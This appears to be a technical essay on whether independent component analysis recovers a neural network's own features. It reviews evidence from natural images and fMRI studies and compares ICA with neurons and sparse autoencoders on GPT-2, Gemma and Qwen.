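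No one could tell from the mixed data alone which pair was original, because both pairs are independent and either could have produced the data through some nonlinear function. This cannot happen in the linear model, because stretching the scale unevenly is not a linear operation. Nonlinear versions of ICA therefore need further assumptions, such as limits on the mixing function or information about how the sources change over time.

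### Brain recordings and natural images

Hyvärinen and Oja describe a test of ICA by Vigário and colleagues, who recorded magnetic signals from a person's head with 122 sensors. They asked the person to blink, move their eyes sideways and clench their teeth, and they placed a digital watch a metre away. ICA separated the eye movements, the blinks, the heartbeat and the watch, and found two components for the jaw muscles. The test is convincing because the researchers created most of the disturbances themselves and so knew what ICA should find.

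In ICA's best-known success on images, there were no known true components to check the results against. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) cut 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of natural scenes with trees and leaves. Each patch is a vector of 144 pixel brightnesses. They used a different ICA algorithm, infomax, which passes each output through an S-shaped function and maximises the joint entropy of the results. This favours outputs that share little information.

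They compared the filters it learned, which are its reading directions, with two other sets that also decorrelate the pixels.

| Method | What the filters look like | Average excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Wave patterns across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Symmetric whitening | Single bright or dark pixels with a contrasting surround | 4.5 |
| ICA | Mostly short edges at particular positions and angles | 10.04 |

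All three methods remove the correlations between pixels, so their filters differ because they choose the rotation differently. Correlations show how strong each wave pattern is in the images, but not how the waves line up. An edge occurs where many waves line up at the same place, so a method that uses only correlations cannot detect it. Bell and Sejnowski describe the ICA solution, if it exists, as "a privileged decorrelating matrix".

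The high kurtosis is weak evidence, because their version of infomax assumes heavy-tailed sources and so tends to find them. The edges are stronger evidence, because the algorithm has no built-in information about edges or about which pixels are neighbours. The filters also resemble the responses of simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular positions and angles. Training from several random starting points gave similar results.

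The learned filters only partly match cells in the cortex, because most of the filters detect very fine detail, whereas the cells cover a wide range of scales. The filters' outputs were closer to independent than those of the other methods, but not fully independent. Olshausen and Field had already obtained similar edge detectors by looking for sparse descriptions of images instead of independent ones. Like an SAE, their method can learn more directions than the data have dimensions.

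### A candidate basis for networks

Because ICA can single out axes where PCA cannot, these results made it a natural candidate for finding features in a network's activations.

ICA also doesn't depend on the coordinates in which the activations are stored. If we multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix M, the model becomes Mx = (MA)s, with the same sources. Rotating the residual stream therefore rotates the component directions but leaves the sources unchanged. PCA's directions also rotate with the data, but doubling the scale of one coordinate can change which components PCA finds.

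ICA can therefore test the neuron basis as well as replace it. If each independent source affected only one neuron, the columns of A would lie along the neuron axes, and ICA would return the neurons even though nothing in the method favors them. If the columns pointed in other directions, the activations would have statistical structure that single neurons do not capture.

Liu and Han found that the directions learned by public SAEs for language models were substantially less Gaussian than random directions, even though SAE training does not measure non-Gaussianity. This is a further reason to try ICA, because it suggests that looking directly for non-Gaussian directions could recover some of the same structure without training a large dictionary. The two methods could still find different directions, though, even if both sets are non-Gaussian.

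## Reasons to doubt that independent components are the network's own units

A trained network need not meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorem. Even if it does, the theorem concerns only the statistics of its activations, and later layers may compute with directions other than the independent components.

### More features than dimensions

ICA returns at most one component per dimension. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents three features with directions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87), which lie along lines 60 degrees apart. Like the rare sources in the two-source example, each feature equals ±√10 on 10% of inputs and has an excess kurtosis of 7.

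If we project the activations onto a direction at angle t, the features have weights cos t, cos(t − 60°) and cos(t − 120°). The squares of these weights add up to 3/2 at every angle, so the variance is the same in every direction and whitening changes only the overall scale. The fourth powers also have a constant sum, 9/8. The excess kurtosis is therefore

7 × (9/8) / (3/2)² = 3.5

in every direction. A method that looks for the highest kurtosis has no reason to choose any axis. In FastICA with g(y) = y³, the update multiplies the starting direction by 3.5, and rescaling then returns it to where it began. The algorithm would seem to converge at once, on an arbitrary direction.

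FastICA's usual measure, the average of log cosh y, does vary with the angle. It is about 0.307 along each feature's line and 0.299 halfway between two lines, compared with 0.375 for a Gaussian. The least Gaussian directions, which FastICA looks for, are therefore equal mixtures of two features rather than the features themselves.

No other measure would solve the problem, because ICA's axes have to be perpendicular after whitening, which in this layer means they are perpendicular in the original space too. A perpendicular pair can include at most one of the three lines, so it misses at least two features. Even an axis along one feature's line picks up each of the other two features at half strength.

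The best reply is to stop requiring that the directions form a basis. Overcomplete ICA allows more sources than dimensions, and Wang and Seigal showed that it can sometimes recover the sources' directions. Sparse dictionary learning drops the independence assumption and represents each input with few active entries. In the three-feature layer, about 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, so they all lie on the three lines along the feature directions. A method that looks for such lines could find all three directions.

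The strengths of the features would still be ambiguous on some inputs. If the first and third features both equal √10, the activation vector is the same as when the second feature alone equals √10. A sparse dictionary would attribute this vector to the second feature, because that takes only one entry. This would be correct 18 times out of 19, but no method could identify the exception from the activation vector alone.

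Overlapping directions also make it harder to change one feature without affecting others. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, measure the overlap in a dictionary by the average squared dot product between pairs of directions. For the three features this is 0.25, the lowest possible value for three directions in a plane. Adding one unit along the first direction still changes the dot product with each of the other two by 0.5 in magnitude. Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far such a change can move a model's output from the intended result, and this limit rises with the overlap.

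ICA finds a full basis and reads each component using the inverse of its mixing matrix, so changing one component doesn't change the readings of the others. Replacing ICA with a dictionary makes room for more features, but changing one feature can then change the readings of others.

Miller and colleagues tried to make the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B nearly perpendicular by penalising overlap between them, then fine-tuned the language model around the SAE. Strengthening the penalty did not significantly change accuracy on school mathematics problems. In one test, they replaced a feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman while still solving the problem correctly. But because they had adapted the model to the SAE, the nearly perpendicular features are partly a result of that training and are weak evidence about the original model.

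### Features that occur together

Many concepts depend on one another. Some tend to occur together, such as "doctor" and "hospital", and others are nested, since every dog is an animal.

Suppose a layer adds a vector a to its activations when a text mentions an animal, and a vector d when the animal is a dog. If 10% of texts mention an animal and 5% mention a dog, the "animal" and "dog" features have a correlation of about 0.69. ICA returns uncorrelated components, so it cannot return both features.

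The layer's activation vector is 0 for most inputs, a for other animals and a + d for dogs. ICA would therefore produce axes very close to a and a + d, which represent "animals other than dogs" and "dogs" respectively. The two categories never occur together, but both are rare, so their correlation is only −0.05. Each has an excess kurtosis of about 15, compared with about 5 for "animal". If a later layer uses "animal" as a single quantity, ICA has split it in two.

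Weaker dependence does less harm. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, explain why rare signals that hardly overlap are nearly independent. If two independent features are each present on 1% of inputs, they occur together on one input in 10,000. If they never occur together, changing about one input in 10,000 would make them independent. A model may have thousands of rare, unrelated features, and ICA could treat these as almost independent.

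This reply doesn't cover nested features such as "dog" and "animal", because every dog is an animal, however rare dogs are. ICA's defenders can only answer, correctly, that its components are still valid coordinates and that adding "dogs" to "animals other than dogs" gives "animal" back. But a researcher would have to know which components to add.

### Components without independent sources

Components that look sensible don't prove that independent sources exist. Researchers have debated this in functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. They usually treat each voxel as one sample and use ICA to find maps of activity that vary independently across the brain.

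Daubechies and colleagues tested whether the two most popular algorithms, FastICA and infomax, succeed on such data because the maps are independent. They created pairs of artificial maps with 100 × 100 points. In each map, the values inside a rectangle averaged about 2 and those in the background about −1. They mixed the maps in each pair and used the algorithms to separate them.

The researchers varied how much the active regions overlapped by sliding one rectangle. When the rectangles cover 15% and 20% of the area, the maps are independent if the overlap covers 3%. In one version of the test, both algorithms failed at this overlap but succeeded when the rectangles did not overlap, even though the maps were then dependent. When the rectangles covered only 4% and 5% of the area, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap. The researchers concluded that the size of the active regions mattered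 much more than independence.

The researchers then scanned three people watching two flashing wedges, each covering a third of a disc. With the wedges in one position, their overlap made the two patterns independent within the part of the brain that responds to the disc. The algorithms did at best slightly better at this position than at the others. They usually did better when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the patterns sparser but no longer independent.

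Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the artificial maps were a poor test. In ICA, a source is the whole map, including the background. For the medium and large rectangles, the distribution of values across the whole map has two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero. The standard settings of FastICA and infomax suit sources whose distributions have one peak and heavy tails, so both algorithms should separate these maps poorly even when they are independent.

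To separate the possible causes, Calhoun and colleagues drew independent sources with the same distributions and varied only the size of the active region. They also tried ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm that does not require heavy tails. The table gives the average separation error, where 0 is perfect and below 0.1 is good.

| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax | ICA-EBM |
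|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.001 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

ICA-EBM separated the sources in all four cases, so a suitable algorithm needed only independence. FastICA and infomax did best with the very large region, the least sparse case by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. Calhoun and colleagues took this as direct evidence against the claim that these algorithms select for sparsity.

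This last result is less damaging than it seems, because a map that is active almost everywhere is inactive in only a few places. Calhoun and colleagues point out that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero, and that researchers normally subtract the average before using ICA. After that step, a few inactive places stand out just as a few active ones would. Both groups' simulations make sense if FastICA and infomax respond to heavy tails, which rare signals usually have and independent signals may lack.

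Calhoun and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the wedges, so the finding that ICA worked better on sparser but less independent patterns still stands. They also accept that ICA can separate some sources that are not strictly independent. The two groups disagree about what the algorithms optimize, but neither gives a reason to infer that sources are independent because ICA separated them.

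In a language model, researchers can at least check how independent the components are. If two outputs with variance one are independent, the average product of their squares is 1. In the three-feature layer, it is about 2.17 for every perpendicular pair of axes, so this check would reveal that ICA had failed. Repeating ICA from different starting points also helps, because *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* lists noise and local optima among ICA's practical weaknesses. But a component that appears in every run may still depend on the others.

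### Different text, different axes

ICA's axes can move a long way when researchers choose different text, as in the example of the layer that represents "plural" at 37 degrees and "French" at 127 degrees.

Suppose that in one dataset the features "French" and "plural" are each present at strength 1 on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. ICA then finds axes at 37 and 127 degrees. In a second dataset, 10% of the words are French, half of these are plural, and no other words are plural, so "plural" is nested inside "French", as "dog" was inside "animal". One axis stays close to 127 degrees and represents French singulars, while the other moves from 37 to about 82 degrees and represents French plurals.

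The axis associated with plurals has moved by 45 degrees, but the layer computes the same function as before. An English plural still produces the activation vector (0.8, 0.6). The change in the axes therefore can't reflect a change in how the network computes.

Daubechies and colleagues found a similar effect in real recordings. They analysed brain activity from people looking at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes. In the original recordings, where the categories alternated, ICA found a single component for looking at pictures. They then rearranged the same data so that each recording contained only one category, and restricted the analysis to one brain region. ICA now produced maps that identified the category with 82% accuracy for FastICA and 89% for infomax.

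In ICA's defence, a feature is a property of inputs, so any method of finding features must refer to inputs in some way. A network also learns its features from its training data, so text like the training data is a natural choice for fitting ICA. Researchers could fit ICA to several kinds of text and see which components recur. Recurring components are unlikely to be accidents of one dataset, but a component that appears only in computer code could be just as real, because the network may use it only there.

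### Whitening and the scale of a signal

ICA searches for its axes in whitened data, but later layers of the network receive the activations at their original scale.

Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 10 in the original activations and another has 0.01. If a neuron in the next layer gives both a weight of 1, the first component typically changes its input a thousand times as much. If the weights are instead 0 and 1,000, only the second component affects the neuron. ICA returns the same two components in both cases because it doesn't use the next layer's weights.

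Whitening is reversible, so the scale isn't lost. The columns of the mixing matrix record how much each component adds to the activations, and researchers can combine them with gradients to estimate each component's effect on the output. But these estimates come after ICA has chosen the axes, so they don't help it choose between two equally non-Gaussian sets of axes that later layers use differently.

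Researchers often remove the directions with the least variance before running ICA, to avoid fitting components to noise. This assumes that low-variance directions are unimportant, but in the example above, removing them could discard the only component that the next layer uses.

### Judging components by how interpretable they look

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a method's results against. Klindt and colleagues face the same problem with sparse coding and propose using measures of interpretability instead.

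The argument that ICA's components are the network's own units because they are interpretable can be circular. Researchers look for non-Gaussian directions because directions that people can interpret tend to be non-Gaussian. A heavy-tailed direction is strongly active on only a few inputs, and those inputs are likely to have something obvious in common, whether or not any later layer uses the direction.

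Making word vectors easier to interpret does not necessarily make them better at prediction. In earlier work summarised by Klindt and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues compared sparse, non-negative word vectors with vectors from singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA. Both kinds predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. In a test of interpretability, people had to find the word that did not belong in a group, and precision rose from 46% for the SVD vectors to 92% for the sparse ones.

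The reasoning behind ICA is not entirely circular, because the algorithm has no access to labels or descriptions and could have found heavy-tailed directions that made no sense to anyone. If its components turn out to be interpretable, that would be a discovery about the link between heavy tails and meaning, but it would not show that the network uses them.

To support the claim that independent components are the network's own units, researchers need evidence that wasn't used to choose the directions. They can change a component's activation and measure the effect on the output, or apply the same method to a network with random weights. The second test matters because Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features from transformers with random weights can receive explanation scores as high as those from trained ones.

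### Choosing a basis from the computation

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by choosing directions according to their effect on later layers. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, developed a method that does this. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions but that the features need not align with its neurons. Their method works as follows:

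1. Whiten each layer's activations and remove directions that hardly vary.
2. Start at the last layer and work backwards. For each input, calculate the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much a small change along each direction in one layer changes each feature in the next.
3. Stack the Jacobians for all the inputs and use singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions with the largest overall effects.
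4. Remove the directions with no effect, and rescale the others in proportion to their effects.

The last step puts back a scale that reflects what the next layer uses, which addresses the objection to whitening. The result still depends on the data, because both the whitening and the Jacobians are computed from a dataset. If a ReLU neuron is never active in that dataset, its gradient is zero throughout, so the Jacobians contain no information about what it would do on other text. Even in a purely linear layer, where the original Jacobian is the same for every input, whitening would make the final axes depend on the data.

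The method gave useful results on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Across the middle layers of the five networks, about 14 directions in the PCA basis seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 in the new basis. However, the new basis's features were not consistently easier to interpret than PCA's. The new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three.

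It did better on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In every layer of all five classifiers, it needed fewer connections than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. It also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, which PCA had spread over several. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to the average for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that later layers use the direction, but it doesn't make the classifier better in practice, because the correction requires the true labels.

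On GPT-2 small, the gains largely disappeared. A token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions the researchers examined. Most of the other directions were hard to interpret, and the PCA directions were about as interpretable. In both bases, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the connections between features without raising the loss by more than 0.1. They could remove slightly more in the new basis, but the results were noisy and the remaining connections were still too dense to understand.

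Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their method's assumption. If so, their method fails for the same reason ICA fails on the three-feature layer. They may also have used too little data, since a smaller language model gave clearer results with a larger dataset. They think even a similar improvement on GPT-2 would not have been enough for their purposes. Their baseline was PCA, so the results do not show whether ICA would have done better or worse.

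Another proposal is to rotate each layer's activations until the Jacobian is sparse, then undo the rotation before the next computation so that the network's output doesn't change. Each coordinate would then affect as few coordinates in the next layer as possible. This can identify a basis in some cases where singular value decomposition can't. If two coordinates each affect only one coordinate in the next layer, by the same amount, their singular values are equal, so singular value decomposition can't distinguish the original axes from a rotation of them. But the Jacobian has two non-zero entries on the original axes and four after a 45-degree rotation, so the sparsity criterion selects the original axes.

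Critics object that under superposition no rotation can give every feature its own coordinate. One answer is that the network may still have a preferred basis whose concepts differ from ours. If dog heads and car fronts never appear together in the training data, training might not require the network to distinguish them, and a coordinate that responds to both could represent a single concept.

The critics reply that a network can distinguish two features that share a coordinate. For example, it could store a dog-head score of 1.5 as 101.5 and a car-front score of 1.5 as −98.5. As long as the two features don't occur together, a nonlinear layer could use the sign to tell which one is present and then recover its score. The example shows that features can share a coordinate without representing the same concept, though it is artificial and real networks may not store features this way.

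A layer may also have no single basis that suits every circuit that reads from it. Suppose that a model represents each of 1,000 animals as a combination of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, with one dimension for each attribute. One circuit might read the "elephant" direction to recall facts about elephants, while another reads "furry" to predict allergies. The elephant circuit may need up to 50 connections if the coordinates are attributes, and the allergy circuit may need 1,000 if they are animals.

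One could object that the attributes are the real units, since an elephant in such a model is nothing more than its attributes. Treating attributes as the units would reasonably describe how the activations are built, but it would make the circuits that use whole animals look complicated. ICA and the two Jacobian methods each look for one set of axes per layer, so none of them could give a simple description of both the circuits that use attributes and those that use whole animals.

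### Which objections also apply to neurons and SAEs

Most of these difficulties are not specific to ICA, and its rivals have some of them in a different form.

| Difficulty | Neuron basis | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| More features than dimensions | Yes | Mostly avoided, but features can be ambiguous when their directions overlap |
| Dependent features | Not for choosing the axes, which assume nothing about independence | Yes, for nested features |
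| Results even without the expected structure | Yes, because an untrained layer has neurons too | Yes, because training always produces a dictionary |
| Dependence on the dataset | Only for the neurons' labels | For both the directions and their labels |
| Scale that differs from importance | Yes, because the size of an activation doesn't show its effect | Yes, because reconstruction favours directions with large variance |
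| Circular use of interpretability | Only if researchers select neurons that look interpretable | Yes, if they favour sparse features for this reason and then cite their interpretability |

Nested features affect SAEs because an SAE is trained to use few active entries. It can represent a dog with one entry along a + d instead of two entries for "animal" and "dog". The single entry hides what dogs share with other animals, so SAEs can split "animal" in much the same way as ICA does.

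SAEs also lack ICA's guarantee of a unique answer under known conditions. Miller and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, say that SAE features overlap so strongly that no canonical dictionary can be found. In theory, a sparse enough representation can still be unique, but it has to be sparser when the directions overlap more.

The neuron basis has a clear advantage when the dataset changes, because its axes stay the same whatever text is used. A neuron's apparent meaning can still change, as it did for the BERT neuron that seemed to respond to song titles in only one dataset.

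## Independent component analysis tested on trained networks

ICA has worked well on word embeddings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found axes that have readable meanings and recur across languages. Musil and Mareček (2024) assessed how interpretable such axes are with an automated version of the word intruder test, where the task is to spot the word that does not belong in a group.

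Agreement across languages is informative because separately trained embeddings have unrelated coordinates. For example, coordinate 5 in an English model need not correspond to coordinate 5 in a Japanese one. ICA finds the same components whichever coordinates it starts from, so if it finds the same axis in both models, the two sets of words must be arranged in similar ways.

Liu and Han ran ICA on the token embeddings of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In Qwen's embeddings, "king" and "queen" both score highly on a component that they labelled "royal". "Queen" also scores highly on components for "woman, female" and the letter Q, and "king" on one for the letter K. "Actor" and "actress" share components for acting and film, and "actress" also scores highly on the female component. Neither "king" nor "actor" has a male component among its five strongest, although "father" does. The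 familiar formula "king" minus "man" plus "woman" does not show this asymmetry. However, Liu and Han show only five components per word, so "king" could have a weaker male component.

Embeddings are an easier case than later layers because each token has one fixed vector. In those layers, the vector for "bank" depends on all the text before it.

### The 2023 comparison

Much of ICA's reputation for failing in language models comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The researchers mainly studied two small Pythia models, with residual streams of 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They compared SAE features with ICA components, principal components, random directions and the residual stream's original coordinates, using 150 directions for each method.

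They scored the directions with OpenAI's automated method. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each direction, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the direction's activations on ten text fragments, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Even SAE features often scored poorly. The first five in layer 1 ranged from −0.11, for a feature described as actions performed by a subject or object, to 0.57, for one described mainly as the number 5.

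SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA was comparable in layer 4, and the SAEs offered minimal improvement in the final layer. The researchers call ICA the best of the alternatives they considered, and they found the stream's original coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. So although the result hurt ICA's reputation, it also favoured ICA over the original coordinates.

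Because ICA converged slowly, the researchers fitted it to about 4 million activations from the residual stream, while they trained the SAEs on 5 to 50 million.

The researchers also checked whether the scoring was unfair to ICA. An ICA component counts as active on half of the activation space, while an SAE feature stays at zero until the input passes a threshold. They ran a version of ICA that allowed only a fixed number of active components per token, matching the average for an SAE. The difference in activity explained only a small part of the gap. When the test fragments were all random, every method scored lower, but the SAEs stayed ahead, especially in early layers.

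ICA finds at most one component per dimension, so it cannot recover every feature if superposition packs in more features than dimensions. This limit cannot be the whole reason for ICA's lower scores, because SAEs with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable, feature by feature, as larger ones. But a small SAE can keep the patterns that are easiest to capture and leave the rest as error, whereas a full ICA basis has to account for everything. That error can worsen the model's predictions. Replacing the layer-2 activations of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40.

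The comparison provides little evidence about which directions the network uses, because Heap and colleagues later found that similar automated scores can overlap for trained and random networks. The 2023 researchers also ran a causal test, in which they edited the stream while the model completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to". They needed fewer edits to change the answer with SAE features than with principal components, but they did not test ICA this way.

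### ICA and MLP neurons

The residual stream is a poor place to compare ICA with neurons. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the scoring inside the MLPs, where there is more reason to think the neuron basis is privileged, but they fitted ICA there to only about 1 million activations.

Many SAE features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were "dead", meaning they never activated. When an SAE had twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, except in the early layers. The scoring procedure skips directions that rarely activate, so an SAE's average score covers only the remaining features.

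The discussion of these results compares SAE features with neurons but does not rank ICA against either. The researchers attribute ICA's strong results among the alternatives to its search for non-Gaussian directions, but they support this with features from the residual stream. The correlation there between a feature's kurtosis and its interpretability score is weak, at 0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about SAEs and ICA in the residual stream than about ICA and MLP neurons.

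### Making ICA converge

Liu and Han blame ICA's reputation on off-the-shelf implementations. The 2023 comparison used one of these, from scikit-learn, a general-purpose software library.

Such versions work poorly on language models partly because a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. Suppose 999 vectors have length 1 and one has length 100. The long vector contributes about 91% of the total squared length, so it dominates the covariance matrix that FastICA uses for whitening. Liu and Han divide every activation vector by its own length before whitening, which would reduce the long vector's contribution in this example to 0.1%.

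This row normalisation discards each vector's length. Transformer layers also normalise the residual stream in a way that removes most differences in length, so the change brings the data closer to what those layers process. It complicates the theory, however, because dividing all of a token's components by the same number means they are no longer strictly independent, even if the original sources were.

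Liu and Han also relaxed the rule for deciding when FastICA has finished. The usual rule requires every component to change by less than 0.0001 in an update, so a few oscillating components can make a whole layer fail. If a layer fails the strict rule, they accept it once 95% of its components meet the threshold, and mark the others as unstable. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, this allows about 38 unstable components per layer.

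The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed.

| Activations used for fitting | Strict rule, raw | Strict rule, normalised | Relaxed rule, raw | Relaxed rule, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, normalisation and the lower standard together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and reduced the total number of updates by 21.5%. Normalisation alone accounted for six of the eight extra layers, and the other two passed only because the standard was lower.

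If a layer still fails, Liu and Han halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. When a layer has fewer components than dimensions, the components don't form a full basis, so ICA loses its advantage of keeping all the information.

FastICA can converge without finding the right directions. Nine layers passed with only 1,000 activations, more than passed under the strict rule with a million. A thousand points in 768 dimensions can contain many chance patterns, and FastICA can converge on those too.

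The new procedure also doesn't show that poor implementation caused the 2023 result. Liu and Han did not rerun that comparison on Pythia or test whether their version's components are easier to interpret than the old version's. More data cannot explain any improvement, since they fitted each layer to 1 million activations, fewer than the 4 million used in 2023.

### What people made of the components

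To find out whether the components have recognisable meanings, Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 converged ones from each of their three models, including some from the embeddings. An annotator read the text that activated each component most strongly, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences to test the label.

One GPT-2 component, labelled "after", scored −22.4 on the word "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score at that position to −1.0. The sign is arbitrary, so only the size of the score matters. Another component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon in a video game and 0.2 on a similarly worded sentence about leaving before dinner.

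| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Annotators found some label for 142 of the 150 components. A second auditor wrote matched prompts for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of the labels supported and six partially supported. Six of the eight components without a clear label had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, while the "after" component had an excess kurtosis of 298. This fits the idea that heavy-tailed directions are easier to interpret.

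The audit has no control or blind comparison between methods, because nobody labelled original coordinates, random directions or SAE features under the same protocol. The second auditor also saw the first label before testing it. Writing contrasting sentences is a more demanding test than looking at the strongest examples, which is what Szegedy and colleagues did, but we don't know how many random directions would pass it.

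Many of the labels also describe simple patterns. Of the 150 components, 54 mainly responded to particular words and 11 to surface features such as initial letters. Others were more abstract, such as a Gemma component that responded to references to one of two recently mentioned alternatives.

Liu and Han measured how much context each component needs. They gave the model only the last token of a passage, then the last two, and so on up to 11, and recorded the shortest stretch that put the component back among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. Most components in early layers needed only a token or two. The components that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

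Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. Liu and Han suggest that heavy-tailed components are easy to label because their triggers are visible in a short piece of text. This result also makes it more important to test networks with random weights, because ICA might find components for "after" or the letter Z before any training. Liu and Han do not report this test.

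### The same word in different contexts

A case study gives better evidence that ICA can detect something the network computes. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that used "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a riverbank. In GPT-2's embedding layer, all four occurrences have identical components, including one for "bank, mortgage". In later layers, the first financial use activates components for finance and investment, and the first river use activates components for water, sitting and outdoor areas.

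The last occurrence of "bank" is in the phrase "then a bank of earth", but several of its strongest components still concern finance. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at "bank" it has not processed "of earth", and the words just before it were about accounts and vaults. A human label based on the whole sentence would have been wrong about the network's state at that point.

### Predicting topics and editing them

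Liu and Han also tested ICA on two tasks from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The first, sparse probing, measures how much of a concept a few components capture. To recognise world news, for example, the benchmark averages each component's activation over an article, picks the components that best separate world news from other articles, and trains a simple classifier on only those components.

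Across eight datasets and two layers from each model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, another dictionary method that needs little training. It also beat smaller SAEs in the one Gemma layer where Liu and Han could compare them.

The result is notable because the SAE offers many more features to choose from, about 16,000 in Gemma. ICA offers at most 4,608, counting the positive and negative sides of each component separately, as Liu and Han do. When ICA and PCA both keep all the dimensions, ICA's win over PCA must come from the choice of rotation, because apart from differences in scale, the two methods represent the same whitened data on different axes. But the comparison leaves out the original coordinates and random rotations, so it can't show whether ICA improves on the basis in which the model stores its activations.

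The second task, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether a few components can be edited without affecting other concepts:

1. Train a classifier for each topic.
2. Find the components most associated with one topic.
3. Set those components to zero and rebuild the activation vector.
4. Measure how much the score for that topic changes, and how much the scores for other topics change.

Removing a good set of components should affect the chosen topic much more than other topics. ICA did better than public SAEs when the benchmark removed a small or medium number of components, but SAEs caught up, and sometimes overtook it, when the number was large. This is partly because ICA has fewer options to remove. Removing 500 takes away about a third of its 1,536 in a full GPT-2 layer, but a much smaller share of a large SAE dictionary.

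The task measures the effect on classifiers that the researchers trained, not on the model's text. This makes it weaker evidence that the model uses a direction than Arora and colleagues' interventions on neurons, which changed the model's answers.

### How good a yardstick are SAEs?

Competitive scores against SAEs are only impressive if the benchmark scores reflect how good the features are. Liu and Han cite David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which warns that targeted probe perturbation can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings, and they advise against relying on it alone.

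Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raised a broader doubt about SAEs. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features from a set of 3,200. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

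The researchers then trained SAEs on language models while keeping part of each SAE random. In one version, they froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values. In another, they froze the parts that determine when a feature is active. In a third, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Measure | Best partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
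|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. This weakens the argument for both SAEs and ICA, because ICA's best quantitative results come from the same kind of test.

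The partly random SAEs could still learn a good deal, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. A random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but turning it 37 degrees towards that feature can raise their cosine similarity to about 0.6. The results show that the benchmarks do not require close alignment with true features, but they leave open how much structure the fully trained SAEs found.

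### Where ICA and SAEs agree

If both methods found the same directions, that would be some evidence that those directions reflect structure in the activations. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, ignoring sign. The table shows the lowest, middle and highest similarity among the components in the human audit.

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
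|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

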